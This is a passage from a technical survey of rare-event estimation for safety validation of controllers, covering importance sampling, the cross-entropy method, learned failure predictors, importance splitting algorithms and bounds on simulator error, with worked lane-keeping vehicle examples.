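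Limiting the weights makes the variance finite, but Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* that finite variance alone does not make the estimate stable for a given number of runs. They first look for a proposal that covers the failures, then refine it under a constraint that keeps the variance finite.

The limit does allow a guaranteed upper bound. Weighted results are no longer just 0 or 1, so binomial intervals such as Clopper-Pearson do not generally apply. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a bound that takes the observed variance into account. With confidence 1 − δ,

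p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ) / k) + 7W ln(2/δ) / (3(k − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the values w·z and W is the largest possible weight.

The method was tested on starting conditions for two systems. For a car braking behind another, the gap between the bound and the true failure probability of 0.00845 shrank roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of runs, compared with 1/√k for plain sampling. For a quadrotor, the learned failure region missed some failures and the gain was small. With a million runs, the bound was 0.0138 with importance sampling and 0.0143 with plain sampling, while the true failure probability was about 0.0137.

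These failures were fairly common. For rarer ones, the last term of the bound can be far larger than the probability being estimated. If the analyst draws half of 10,000 lane-keeping excursions from the swapped model, with W = 2 and 95 per cent confidence, that term alone is 0.0017, about 600 times the true probability. Plain sampling with no crashes in 10,000 excursions would give a bound of 0.0003. The weighted bound is larger because it must cover crashes that the proposal missed, each with a weight of up to 2. The pure swap gave a much narrower interval because we could prove that every crash has the weight 4⁻⁹. For very rare failures, a guarantee from few runs therefore depends on knowing a property of the system such as this fixed crash weight.

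### Learning a proposal from failures

The *cross-entropy method* adjusts the proposal automatically:

1. Choose a family of proposals with adjustable parameters, and start with one that produces at least a few crashes.
2. Simulate runs from the current proposal and calculate the weight of each crash.
3. Choose the parameters that make the weighted crashes most probable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the parameters settle, then estimate the probability from fresh runs.

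In step 3, the analyst chooses the parameters of Q that maximise Σ w(ω) z(ω) ln Q(ω). This is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy between the ideal proposal and Q, which measures how badly Q matches the ideal proposal.

For the lane-keeping vehicle, let the only parameter be the probability a of a rise. Step 3 then has a simple solution:

new a = Σ w z · (number of rises) / Σ w z · (number of steps).

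This is the fraction of steps in crashing excursions that are rises, with each excursion counted according to its weight. With the original a = 0.2 as the starting value, a thousand excursions will almost certainly contain no crash, so the formula becomes 0/0. With a = 0.5, about one excursion in ten crashes, and one round raises a to about 0.82, slightly above 0.8 because under the ideal proposal the vehicle never falls back from 1 to 0. Sampling with a = 0.82 is practically as precise as the swap.

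Jégourel and colleagues brought this approach to statistical model checking, using one parameter for each type of transition in the model's description rather than one for each pair of states. This keeps the number of parameters small even when the model has a huge number of states. They showed that the best setting is unique up to a common scaling factor, but did not prove that their iterations always reach it. More recently, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) combined the cross-entropy method with defensive sampling to estimate rare error rates of language models.

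If no available starting proposal produces crashes, the analyst can rank runs by a graded score, such as the largest deviation. The analyst first fits a new proposal to the worst tenth of runs, then repeats this with higher score thresholds until the threshold corresponds to a crash. This doesn't work if the score doesn't indicate that a run is getting closer to failure.

Delecki and colleagues replaced the handful of parameters with a neural network that takes the current state and returns a distribution for the next disturbance. Probabilities that the proposal leaves unchanged cancel from the weight, so the tester needs only the ratio of each disturbance's original probability to its new one, and the controller can remain a black box. To get the training started, they replaced the sharp boundary between failure and success with a gradual transition, so that near misses also counted. On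 four simulated systems, their estimates were more accurate than those from plain sampling and earlier importance sampling methods.

### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

An analyst can also learn from a controller's past. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested learned controllers on two simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid had to stay standing from a given starting posture and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. In the other, a car had to drive round a randomly shaped track without hitting a wall. The tester could choose the starting posture or the track but could not control any later randomness.

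Across five separately trained humanoid controllers, the median failure rate was about one in 110,000 episodes. Training had taken fewer than 300,000 episodes, and collecting enough failures for the cross-entropy method would have required far more than that. But earlier versions of the controllers had failed much more often, and the team already had records of those failures.

They used these records to train a *failure predictor*, a model that estimates the probability of failure from a given start. It also took as input how far the controller's training had progressed and how much random noise had been added to its actions, so it could learn from weak versions of the controller and make predictions for the final one. The predictions don't need to be correct in absolute terms, because if the predictor overstates every risk by a factor of ten, it still ranks the starts in the same order,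 and the factor cancels from the weighted estimate.

To find a failure, the team drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random postures and ran the controller only on the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeated both steps until the controller failed. They compared this method with random testing and with replaying starting conditions that had caused failures in training. The table gives the median number of episodes each method needed to find one failure.

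| Task | Random testing | Replaying training failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | no usable failures | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

For the median controller, the predictor reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 198 in driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a humanoid failure, while the predictor took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes for its own training. Replaying old failures is simpler, but a controller may have learned to handle those starts and still fail from others. For one of the five humanoids, none of the replayed starts caused a failure.

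### Drawing starts by the square root of the risk

To estimate the failure probability, Uesato and colleagues had to draw starts at random with known probabilities. They proved that the estimate's variance is smallest if the proposal draws each start x in proportion to its original probability multiplied by √f(x), where f(x) is the probability of failure from x.

Using f(x) itself gives exactly the same variance as plain sampling if later randomness decides whether a run fails, because the safer starts then come up so seldom and have such large weights. For example, suppose two starts are equally common and fail with probabilities 0.01 and 0.0001. Drawing the riskier start 100 times as often as the other leaves the mean squared contribution per run at 0.00505, the same as with plain sampling, while drawing it 10 times as often reduces that figure to 0.003025.

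The true f is unknown, so the procedure uses the predictor's f instead:

1. Draw a start x from the original distribution.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x), and otherwise go back to step 1.
3. Run the controller. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
4. After enough runs, divide the total by the number of runs and multiply by the average of √f over a large set of ordinary starts.

Step 4 needs no extra runs of the controller because the predictor alone supplies √f. An inaccurate predictor increases the variance but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as it assigns a nonzero risk to every start that can lead to failure.

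The team counted an estimate as good if it was within a factor of 3 of the true probability. Reaching that accuracy with 95 per cent confidence took 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the driving task, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These savings, by factors of about 14 and 34, are much smaller than those for finding a failure, because an estimate needs runs from every kind of start that can lead to a failure, not just one bad start.

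The estimates also helped to choose among 50 saved versions of the humanoid controller. After 500,000 episodes, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. The predictor quickly identified the weak versions and led to a choice more than three times as reliable. As on Racetrack, reliability did not increase steadily during training.

The method relies on the final controller failing in ways related to those of its earlier versions. If it has developed a new weakness, the predictor may rate the starting conditions that expose it as safe, and a limited test will then often underestimate the risk. The team expected the predictor's tendency to overstate risks, which comes from training on weaker controllers, to partly offset this. They also suggested running plain sampling in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and using its estimate if it finds several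 failures.

Choosing the start also helps only to the extent that the start determines the risk. If the lane-keeping vehicle starts at a random deviation from 0 to 9, the square-root rule reduces the number of 1,000-step runs needed for a 10 per cent relative standard error from about 2,900 to about 950. If the vehicle always starts in the middle of the lane, there is no other start to choose, so the analyst has to change the disturbances during the run.

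### Finding failures and estimating their probability

Many recent methods only find failures. Some use *diffusion models*, neural networks that turn random noise into realistic samples through a series of small corrections. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained such models to generate sensor errors that make a simulated car collide with another at a crossroads. In each round of training, they kept the 10% of samples that brought the cars closest together and trained the model further on those.

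The results were compared with the true distribution of collisions, which took three weeks of plain sampling on a computer cluster to estimate. The other car could come from any of four directions. *Coverage*, in the last column, measures how much of the variety in the true collisions also appears in the generated ones, with a maximum of 1.

| Other car comes from | True collision probability | Share of generated samples that collide | Coverage |
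|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00000145 | 21.3% | 0.80 |
| West | 0.0000217 | 0.9% | 0.43 |
| East | 0.0000925 | 1.6% | 0.78 |
| North | 0.000757 | 0.5% | 0.90 |

The share of generated samples that collide does not measure the true risk. It is highest for the south, where real collisions are rarest, and lowest for the north, where they are about 500 times as common. Plain sampling took 707 million runs to produce 1,028 collisions for the south, so finding them with the diffusion model takes far less computation. A cross-entropy method limited to a single Gaussian distribution found no collisions for the south and had lower coverage than the diffusion model in the other three cases.

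Weighting the samples could in principle turn such a generator into an estimator, but this requires knowing the probability of generating each sample. A diffusion model can reach the same sample through many sequences of corrections, whose probabilities are difficult to add up. A *normalizing flow* transforms simple random numbers through reversible steps, so the probability density of each sample can be calculated exactly. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses flows for this reason, but notes that the weights become unstable if the proposal misses part of the failure region.

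Finding failures is still useful for debugging and improving a controller. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) compressed the 1,000 steps of a diffusion model into one, so that a car could generate possible collisions while driving and avoid them. They trained a separate model for each of the four directions because a single model had missed the other collisions when frequent collisions with cars from the north dominated its training. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) analyses guided diffusion as a form of importance sampling, but its purpose is to find failures more often.

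*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) is also about searching for failures rather than estimating their probability, despite its title. The team tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck as another vehicle cut in ahead of it. Plain sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs, which by the rule of three still allows a collision probability of up to 0.0015. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning caused collisions in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs, but the collisions tended to follow the same pattern. A diffusion model caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and involved more probable sensor errors. Both searches showed that collisions were possible under the assumed sensor noise, but not how often they would occur.

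Other learned methods do estimate a failure probability. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) fits a fast model of where a system fails and uses it to guide the sampling. For systems with random outcomes, it divides the sum of the weighted failures by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. This estimate converges to the true probability as the number of runs grows, but it is biased for a finite number of runs.

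In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used a learned risk score both to train robots and to test them. For a simulated four-legged robot, they used the score to choose bumps and hollows in the ground at each step, and estimated a failure rate of 0.000358 from about 120,000 weighted runs. Plain sampling would have produced about 43 failures in the same number of runs, enough to estimate the rate with a relative standard error of about 15 per cent. Further training lowered the estimated rate to 0.000147.

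Weighting matters more on a physical robot, where every trial is slow. He et al. tested an original and an improved controller on a robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate, running 50 weighted trials with each. The estimated failure rate was 11.2% (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) for the original controller and 3.7% (1.3% to 6.6%) for the improved one. The effective sample size, calculated over all 50 trials rather than just the failures, was 12.44.

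Both tests selected their conditions using the same risk score that guided the training. This saves effort, but failures with low risk scores will be rare in both the training data and the test. The improved controller could then still be prone to these failures even as its estimated failure rate falls. A separate set of unweighted runs, or a second score trained on different data, would be a more independent check.

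## Estimating rare failures by importance splitting

*Importance splitting* doesn't change the model's probabilities, so it avoids a risk of importance sampling, where a poor choice of new probabilities can ruin the estimate. The analyst divides the path to a failure into stages, and whenever a run reaches the next stage, the simulator continues several copies of it from there. Most of the computing time then goes to runs that are already partway to a failure.

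Importance splitting goes back to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on estimating how many particles pass through a barrier. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (Jégourel, Legay and colleagues, 2015) explains it with neutrons in a thick shield. Hardly any neutrons get through, but one that is halfway has a much better chance than one that has just entered. If we divide the shield into layers, the probability of getting through is the product of the probabilities of getting from each layer to the next. Each of these probabilities is larger than the product, so it takes fewer runs to estimate.

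For other systems, a *score function* takes the place of depth in the shield. It gives each state a number that should be higher the closer the system is to failure. The analyst picks a rising series of scores as *levels*, the last of which means failure. With m levels, the failure probability is

p = P(level 1) · P(level 2, given level 1) · … · P(level m, given level m − 1).

Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards brought the method to statistical model checking in 2013 by linking the levels to temporal properties.

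### Fixed effort

The simplest algorithm, *fixed effort*, spends the same number of runs, N, on every stage:

1. Start N runs, and stop each one when it reaches the first level or ends without reaching it.
2. Record what fraction reached the level, and save the complete state of each run that did.
3. Draw N of the saved states at random, with repeats. Continue a run from each, with fresh random numbers, until it reaches the next level or ends.
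4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last level.
5. Multiply the fractions.

If no run gets to the next level, the estimate is 0, and the analyst needs more runs or closer levels.

For an excursion of the lane-keeping vehicle, the score can be the deviation. The excursion starts at deviation 1, the levels are 2 to 10, and a run ends if it returns to 0. The probability q of reaching deviation i + 1 from i before returning to 0 is exactly (4ⁱ − 1)/(4ⁱ⁺¹ − 1).

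| Stage | q | (1 − q)/q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.200 | 4.00 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.238 | 3.20 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.247 | 3.05 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.249 | 3.01 |
| each of the five stages from 5 to 10 | 0.250 | 3.00 |

The product of the nine probabilities is 2.9 in a million, as before. Each estimated fraction has a relative variance of (1 − q)/(qN), and when independent estimates are multiplied, their relative variances approximately add. The last column sums to 28.3, so the relative variance of the result is about 28.3/N. A relative standard error of 10 per cent requires an N of about 2,830, or about 25,000 partial runs over the nine stages. These runs take about 150,000 steps, compared with 58 million for plain sampling. Swapping the probabilities took only 360 steps, but it depended on knowing almost exactly how the vehicle crashes.

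Jégourel and colleagues point out that, for a fixed N, the variance is lowest with many levels of equal probability. But every extra level requires another N partial runs. If all partial runs take the same amount of computation, the total computation for a given variance is smallest when each stage has a probability of about 0.2. Two equal stages for the vehicle, each with a probability of 0.0017, would take about 236,000 partial runs instead of 25,000.

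Splitting also works for the whole 1,000-step drive, where swapping the probabilities failed. The analyst can put the first level at deviation 6, which about 10 per cent of drives reach, and the others at 7, 8, 9 and 10, each with a stage probability of about 0.25. About 2,000 runs per stage then estimate the crash probability of 0.00042 with a relative standard error of 10 per cent. This takes about 5 million steps, compared with more than 230 million for plain sampling. Splitting uses no weights, so hundreds of uneventful steps before a crash do not distort the estimate.

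Jégourel and colleagues give a confidence interval for the result. With σ² as the sum of the (1 − q)/q terms, the 95 per cent interval runs from

p̂ / (1 + 1.96σ/√N) to p̂ / (1 − 1.96σ/√N).

For the excursions, this interval is about 2.4 to 3.6 in a million. It relies on a normal approximation, so its coverage approaches 95 per cent only as N grows.

The lane-keeping vehicle allows a sound interval too. Every run that reaches deviation 5 is in the same state, so the stages are independent experiments. The analyst can calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for each stage, giving each a ninth of the allowed error, and multiply the limits. The resulting interval is much wider, about 1.2 to 6.5 in a million. In most systems, runs reach a level in many different states and copies of the same run share a past. The stages then aren't independent, so this calculation doesn't apply.

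### RESTART

Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano published a different algorithm, RESTART, in 1991. It makes copies as soon as a run crosses a level instead of waiting for a whole batch:

1. Choose the levels and a number R.
2. Simulate a run. Each time it rises past a level, add R − 1 copies, which continue from the same state with their own random numbers.
3. End a copy when it falls back below the level at which it began, but let the run it came from continue.
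4. Count each failure as 1/Rᵏ, where k is the number of levels at which the algorithm makes copies on the way up.
5. Divide the total by the number of runs started in step 2.

With R = 4 and copying at deviations 2 to 9, each crash of the lane-keeping vehicle counts as 1/4⁸, or 1/65,536. Splitting raises the average number of crashes per excursion from 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.19. With R = 10 the average would be 286, but four excursions in five would still not get past deviation 1. The crashes would come in huge batches of closely related trajectories, and each batch would provide little more information than a single crash. R should therefore be roughly the inverse of the stage probability.

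The original run can continue indefinitely, since only the copies end when they fall back. This makes RESTART convenient for measuring a failure rate per step over one very long drive.

### Adaptive levels

Good levels can be hard to find by hand. In one of Jégourel and colleagues' models, ten counters had to reach their maximum together, and scores ranged from 0 to 99. With 500 runs per stage and evenly spaced levels, no run succeeded until the last two levels were about 5 apart. By trial and error, they settled on levels of 80, 90, 95 and 99.

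*Adaptive multilevel splitting* finds the levels as it goes:

1. Simulate N runs to the end, and note the highest score that each one reaches. Set the estimate to 1.
2. Find the K-th lowest of these scores and call it Z. If Z is the score for failure, go to step 6.
3. Delete every run whose highest score is Z or less, and multiply the estimate by the fraction of runs that remain.
4. Replace each deleted run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. Keep the survivor's path up to its first state with a score above Z, and simulate the rest with fresh random numbers.
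5. Return to step 2.
6. Multiply the estimate by the fraction of runs that end in failure.

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proves that a correct version of this algorithm gives the right probability on average for any score function, any N and any K. The main mistake to avoid is mishandling tied scores. Among 1,000 excursions of the lane-keeping vehicle, about 800 never get past deviation 1, so they tie for the lowest score. Even with K = 1, the algorithm has to delete all 800 at once and multiply its probability estimate by 0.2.

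Suppose a program instead deletes one run per round, multiplies the estimate by 0.999, and lets the other tied runs serve as parents. It needs about 4,000 rounds to clear deviation 1, by which time the estimate has fallen to 0.018. The final estimate is about 5 × 10⁻¹³, millions of times too low. On a problem with a true probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, Bréhier and colleagues got 6 × 10⁻¹¹ from this mistake and 1.4 × 10⁻¹² from another way of mishandling ties.

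*Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Gozzo, 2025) applies the algorithm to pricing financial options and reviews the theoretical results on its accuracy. Its pseudocode deletes exactly K runs even when more are tied at the cutoff, and keeps the remaining tied runs as possible parents, so that step needs to change when scores are whole numbers.

For K = 1 and large N, Gozzo shows that the relative variance lies between −ln p/N for the best score and about 2/(pN) for the worst. For the excursions these limits are 12.8/N and about 700,000/N, while plain sampling has 350,000/N, so a very bad score can give twice the variance of plain sampling. The lane-keeping vehicle's 28.3/N is close to the best possible, and it can't get much closer because the deviation moves in whole steps. For K greater than 1, nobody has proved in general that the errors approach a normal distribution.

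Jégourel and colleagues compared the fixed and adaptive algorithms on three models with failure probabilities of about one in a million. The largest model, with 150 dining philosophers, had about 10¹⁴⁴ states. A single estimate took between 1.7 and 15 seconds. Plain sampling would have needed between 41 minutes and 30 hours to reach the same standard deviation, more than a thousand times as long in every case.

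Some of these fast estimates were imprecise, however. With six fixed levels, the estimates for one model had a standard deviation of 7.7 × 10⁻⁷, about three quarters of the probability being estimated. Averaging five parallel estimates reduced this to 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, lower than the adaptive algorithm's standard deviation for a single estimate.

### Saving and restarting a run

Every version of splitting requires a simulator that can save a run and continue it later. The saved state has to include everything that affects the rest of the run. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which estimates rare failures of communication networks, each checkpoint holds all the simulator state needed for a restart. For a learned controller, the saved state includes the controller's memory. In the example of the vehicle with the drifting memory unit, if the program saved only the deviation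 and cleared the memory at each restart, every copy would steer as if it had just set off, and the estimate would miss the higher failure rate after step 50,000.

Each copy must also include the monitor's state. For example, if the deviation must fall below 2 within 20 steps of exceeding 5, the copy must include how many of the 20 steps have passed. For some combinations of time limits, a monitor has to store its verdict on every recent step, so Jégourel and colleagues restricted their logic to formulas for which the saved state stays small.

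A copy should inherit everything except the state of the random number generator. If the copies share that state, they all draw the same numbers and follow the same trajectory.

Even with fresh random numbers, copies differ only if something random happens after they are made. Some simulators draw the weather for the whole drive at the start, and if nothing else is random, a copy made halfway through will do exactly what the original did. *Subset simulation* handles this case by making small random changes to the starting conditions and keeping the changes that still lead to the current level.

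Importance splitting requires saving and copying a system's state partway through a run, which nobody can do with a real vehicle in the middle of a skid. *Model Checking as Control* (2015) describes splitting on a real system as a grand challenge.

Saved states can also be used to compare controllers. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) continues each checkpoint under several control policies and compares how often they fail from there. An analyst could likewise test two steering controllers from the same dangerous positions. This shows which one recovers better, but not which one crashes less often, because the second controller might never get into the positions that the first one reached. Recurrent networks are also harder to compare this way, because one network can't use another's saved memory.

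Few published studies seem to use splitting on neural controllers. Most evidence of how well it works comes from models of protocols, queues, molecules and failing components.

### Choosing a score

The ideal score for a state is the probability of failure from that state. In *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014), this score gave a variance close to the theoretical ideal, while simpler scores gave results that appeared persistently biased. Nobody knows this probability in advance, so in practice people use a substitute score.

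If the system has a formal model, a program can search backwards from the failure states and count the fewest transitions from each state to a failure. For the lane-keeping vehicle, this distance is 10 minus the deviation. The count ignores how likely the transitions are, so a state one very improbable step from failure gets a higher score than a state five likely steps away.

An analyst can also derive the splitting levels from the requirement. The railway signalling paper *Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking* (2016) replaces the rare property with a chain of properties, each of which implies the previous one. For a vehicle, the chain might be "the deviation reaches 4", "reaches 7" and "reaches 10". Property margins give a finer score and also work with ordinary simulation code.

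In 2015 Jégourel and colleagues expected that statistical learning would produce good scores automatically. Many reinforcement-learning methods already train a *value function*, a network that predicts the total future reward from a state. If a crash earns −1, everything else earns 0 and later rewards count in full, the value of a state is minus the probability of a crash. Reversing its sign gives the ideal score. Real rewards usually include speed or comfort too, so a low value may only mean a slow journey. A separate failure predictor, like the one that Uesato and colleagues trained on weaker controllers, avoids this ambiguity.

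The adaptive algorithm uses only the order of the scores, so the predictions needn't be accurate. But if the network is trained on a good controller, its training data contains very few crashes, so its predictions are likely to be worst in the states that matter most for splitting.

### Including time in the score

A vehicle at deviation 6 with three steps left in the drive cannot crash before the drive ends, however dangerous its position looks, so copying its run wastes computation. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) presents scores that account for timing in systems whose events depend on timers.

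The paper's introductory example is a system with mains power and a backup battery, which fails if the mains goes down while the battery is out for replacement. A replacement falls due 9.8 to 12 time units after the last one and takes up to 0.1, and the mains fails after 18 to 20. The first replacement always ends before the mains can fail, so the shortest route to failure has four events: the battery comes out, goes back in and comes out again, and then the mains goes down. A score that only counts events ignores this timing and puts the start two events away from failure, with the battery coming out once before the mains goes down. The time-sensitive score accounts for all four events because it is computed by searching backwards from the failure and tracking which timer values are possible at each event.

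The main test used a system that fails when four components break down in a certain order before a deadline. Plain sampling gave a failure probability of about 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ after 318 million runs, which took thirty hours. The table shows the estimates and their 95 per cent intervals in units of 10⁻⁷. Depth is the number of events that the backward search covers.

| Method | After 30 minutes | After 50,000 runs |
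|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.8 ± 3.6 | 0 ± 0 |
| Splitting, score without time | 7.1 ± 7.0 | 0 ± 0 |
| Splitting, time-sensitive score, depth 10 | 4.3 ± 1.4 | 3.3 ± 2.6 |
| Splitting, time-sensitive score, depth 22 | 11 ± 4.6 | 4.7 ± 4.3 |

At depth 10, the new score gave a much narrower interval than either alternative. At depth 22 it did worse, and after 30 minutes its interval missed the true value. The system fails after ten events, so the deeper search only added levels that used up computing time. With 20,000 runs instead of 50,000, the results were too unstable to use. Dengler and colleagues acknowledge that the model is quite small and that they designed it to suit their method.

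*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) adds two improvements. The first deals with timers that the simulator sets in advance. If a component's failure time is fixed at the start, every copy of the run inherits it. Redrawing the remaining time, given how long the component has already lasted, lets the copies differ. The second improvement is to stop any run that can no longer fail before the deadline. The estimate stays unbiased only if the backward search is complete, since otherwise the program might stop a run that could still have failed.

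The experiments ran 13 score functions for 20 minutes each on three models, with failure probabilities between 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ and 5.2 × 10⁻⁷. Redrawing the timers helped most on the largest model, where the failure needs an unusual combination of times. It made little difference for a pair of queues, where stopping hopeless runs helped more. On the largest model, one of the time-sensitive scores still had a typical error margin of 47 per cent of the true probability, and 36 per cent at best. If no timer has an upper limit, redrawing provably makes the time-sensitive score based on the order of events identical to the ordinary one, so the ordinary score, which takes less computation, is enough.

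The intervals in both papers are asymptotic, and so far only experiments support the claimed gains in accuracy. Unbiasedness is the main result about error in this field that holds for any number of runs.

### A crash route that the score misses

Like importance sampling, splitting can be unbiased and still give a wrong estimate in nearly every run. Suppose the steering fault from the previous section always sends the vehicle off the road on the first step, from deviation 1. The fault occurs in one excursion in 100,000 and raises the true crash probability to 12.9 in a million.

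The analyst doesn't know about the fault and uses fixed effort with 2,830 runs per stage. With probability 0.97, none of the first-stage runs has the fault. The splitting then proceeds as before and gives an estimate of about 2.9 in a million, with an interval of about 2.4 to 3.6. In the other 3 per cent of cases, a faulty run usually adds 1/2,830 to the estimate, raising it to about 356 in a million. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a single estimate is almost always either less than a quarter of the true probability or far above it.

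This assumes that the score function gives every crash the highest score, wherever it happens, which Jégourel and colleagues state as the minimum requirement for a score. If the program checks only the deviation, it won't count a crash at deviation 1, and the estimate will stay at 2.9 in a million however many runs the analyst makes. The program should therefore use the monitor to detect failures and the score only to choose which runs to copy.

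Bréhier and colleagues observed the same effect, known as *apparent bias*, in a simulated particle that can travel between two valleys by two routes. They tried three scores: the distance from the start, the closeness to the destination and the horizontal position. They ran the whole algorithm six million times for each score, with 100 copies of the particle. When the true probability was roughly 10⁻¹⁰, about nine tenths of the average under the closeness score came from the 1,000 largest results. A sample of a few hundred results would probably have included none of these, and its interval would have been narrow and too low. With distance from the start as the score, most of the average came from ordinary results.

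Comparing several scores is a useful check because each one gives the right answer on average. If their intervals don't overlap, at least one of them probably needs more runs. For an even rarer event, the three intervals for the particle still didn't overlap after six million repetitions. But agreement is weak evidence if the scores all miss the same kind of failure. The deviation, the margin and a value function trained on ordinary drives would all miss the steering fault and give the same estimate of 2.9 in a million.

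Some plain sampling is a better safeguard here. A million ordinary excursions take about 1.7 million steps and produce about 13 crashes, whereas the splitting estimate predicts 3. The recordings would also show that most of the crashes began at deviation 1. The analyst could then estimate the two kinds of crash separately and add the results. Plain sampling stops being practical when the missed route is extremely rare. A fault that occurred once in a billion excursions would add little to this controller's risk, but it could account for nearly all the risk of a controller whose other failures were rarer still.

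Comparing splitting with plain sampling takes fewer simulations on a weakened controller, because it crashes more often. If the deviation rises with probability 0.4 at each step, about 1 in 113 excursions ends in a crash, and plain sampling needs only about 11,000 excursions for a relative standard error of 10 per cent. Splitting should give the same estimate for this controller. A mismatch points to a programming error, such as mishandled ties or an incomplete saved state.

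This comparison would not reveal the steering fault if the fault stayed at one in 100,000, because ordinary crashes would far outnumber it. The analyst can learn more by weakening the system in several ways, such as adding sensor noise, making components fail more often or using earlier versions of the network, and listing every kind of crash that results. Any kind of crash that happens without a rise in the score needs its own levels.

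### Failures without warning

Some failures have no intermediate stages. Suppose a network steers off the road in response to one exact 32-bit sensor reading, and every reading is equally likely and independent of the previous ones. The chance of failure is then one in 4.3 billion at each step. A score that counts matching bits would not help, because a reading with 31 matching bits makes the next reading no more likely to match all 32. Splitting is therefore no better than plain sampling. Importance sampling could make the reading more common only if the analyst already knew which one it was.

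At ten steps a second, one vehicle would encounter this reading about once in 14 years of continuous driving, and a fleet of 10,000 would encounter it about every 12 hours.

Splitting can help if the trigger is a sequence. Suppose the network reacts to four particular 8-bit readings in a row and its memory records how many have arrived. The probability of the four readings is still one in 4.3 billion, but a run copied after the second reading now needs only two more. Each stage has a probability of 1/256, so about 400,000 partial runs give a relative standard error of 10 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 430 billion runs for the same error. To choose these levels, however, the analyst must know that the network keeps a count and where in its memory the count is stored. The analyst has to examine the network to learn this, because the vehicle's position and margin don't change until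 the fourth reading arrives.

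## Checking that the estimate holds outside the test

The estimate of 0.0043 for the lane-keeping vehicle comes from a simulator in which the deviation rises with probability 0.2 at each step. Suppose that probability was measured in a calm week, and on the road it is usually 0.25. The probability of a crash within 10,000 steps is then 0.055, about 13 times the estimate. The 43 crashes in 10,000 simulated runs still give an interval from 0.0031 to 0.0058. A million runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value, because even a sound interval covers only sampling error, not errors in the simulator.

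### How wrong a simulator can be

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For the vehicle's next step, the simulator's probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8 and the road's are 0.25 and 0.75, so the distance is 0.05.

Suppose this distance is at most e at every step, whatever the state. A thought experiment then limits the error over T steps:

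1. Start the simulator and the real system in the same state, and let them share random numbers so that they take the same step as often as possible. They take the same step with probability at least 1 − e.
2. While they agree, they are in the same state, so the same holds for the next step. They agree on all T steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᵀ.
3. If they agree on all T steps, the two runs are identical, and any event happens in both or in neither.
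4. The probabilities of the event therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ, which is never more than T · e.

Reinforcement learning has a related result, the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to bound the error in a predicted total reward. Older proofs added a full e at every step, so over a long horizon the sum exceeds 1, the largest possible probability. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) tightened the bound by tracking how much the two distributions over states still overlap after each step, and they constructed a pair of systems for which the new bound is exact. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from such results that improvement must come from better simulator training rather than better analysis.

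The table applies the bound to a drive of 10,000 steps. Its last two columns give the true crash probability for two simulator errors of the same size. In one, the simulator understates the chance of an outward step by e. In the other, it leaves out a fault that has probability e at each step and throws the vehicle off the road from any position.

| Error per step, e | T · e | 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ | True crash probability, outward steps understated | True crash probability, fault left out |
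|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.055 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 10 | over 0.9999 | 0.0045 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.0043 | 0.099 |
| 0.00000043 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0086 |

The bound has to allow for the missing fault, so it greatly exaggerates the effect of a slightly stronger wind. For the bound to fall below the estimate of 0.0043, e must be less than 0.0043/10,000, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is also the vehicle's failure rate per step. In general, the bound is informative about a rare failure only if the simulator's error per step is smaller than the failure rate per step.

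Measuring the chance of an outward step that precisely would take about 3 trillion observed steps, or roughly 10,000 years of driving. The vehicle crashes about once in 2.3 million steps, so counting crashes on the road would be much quicker.

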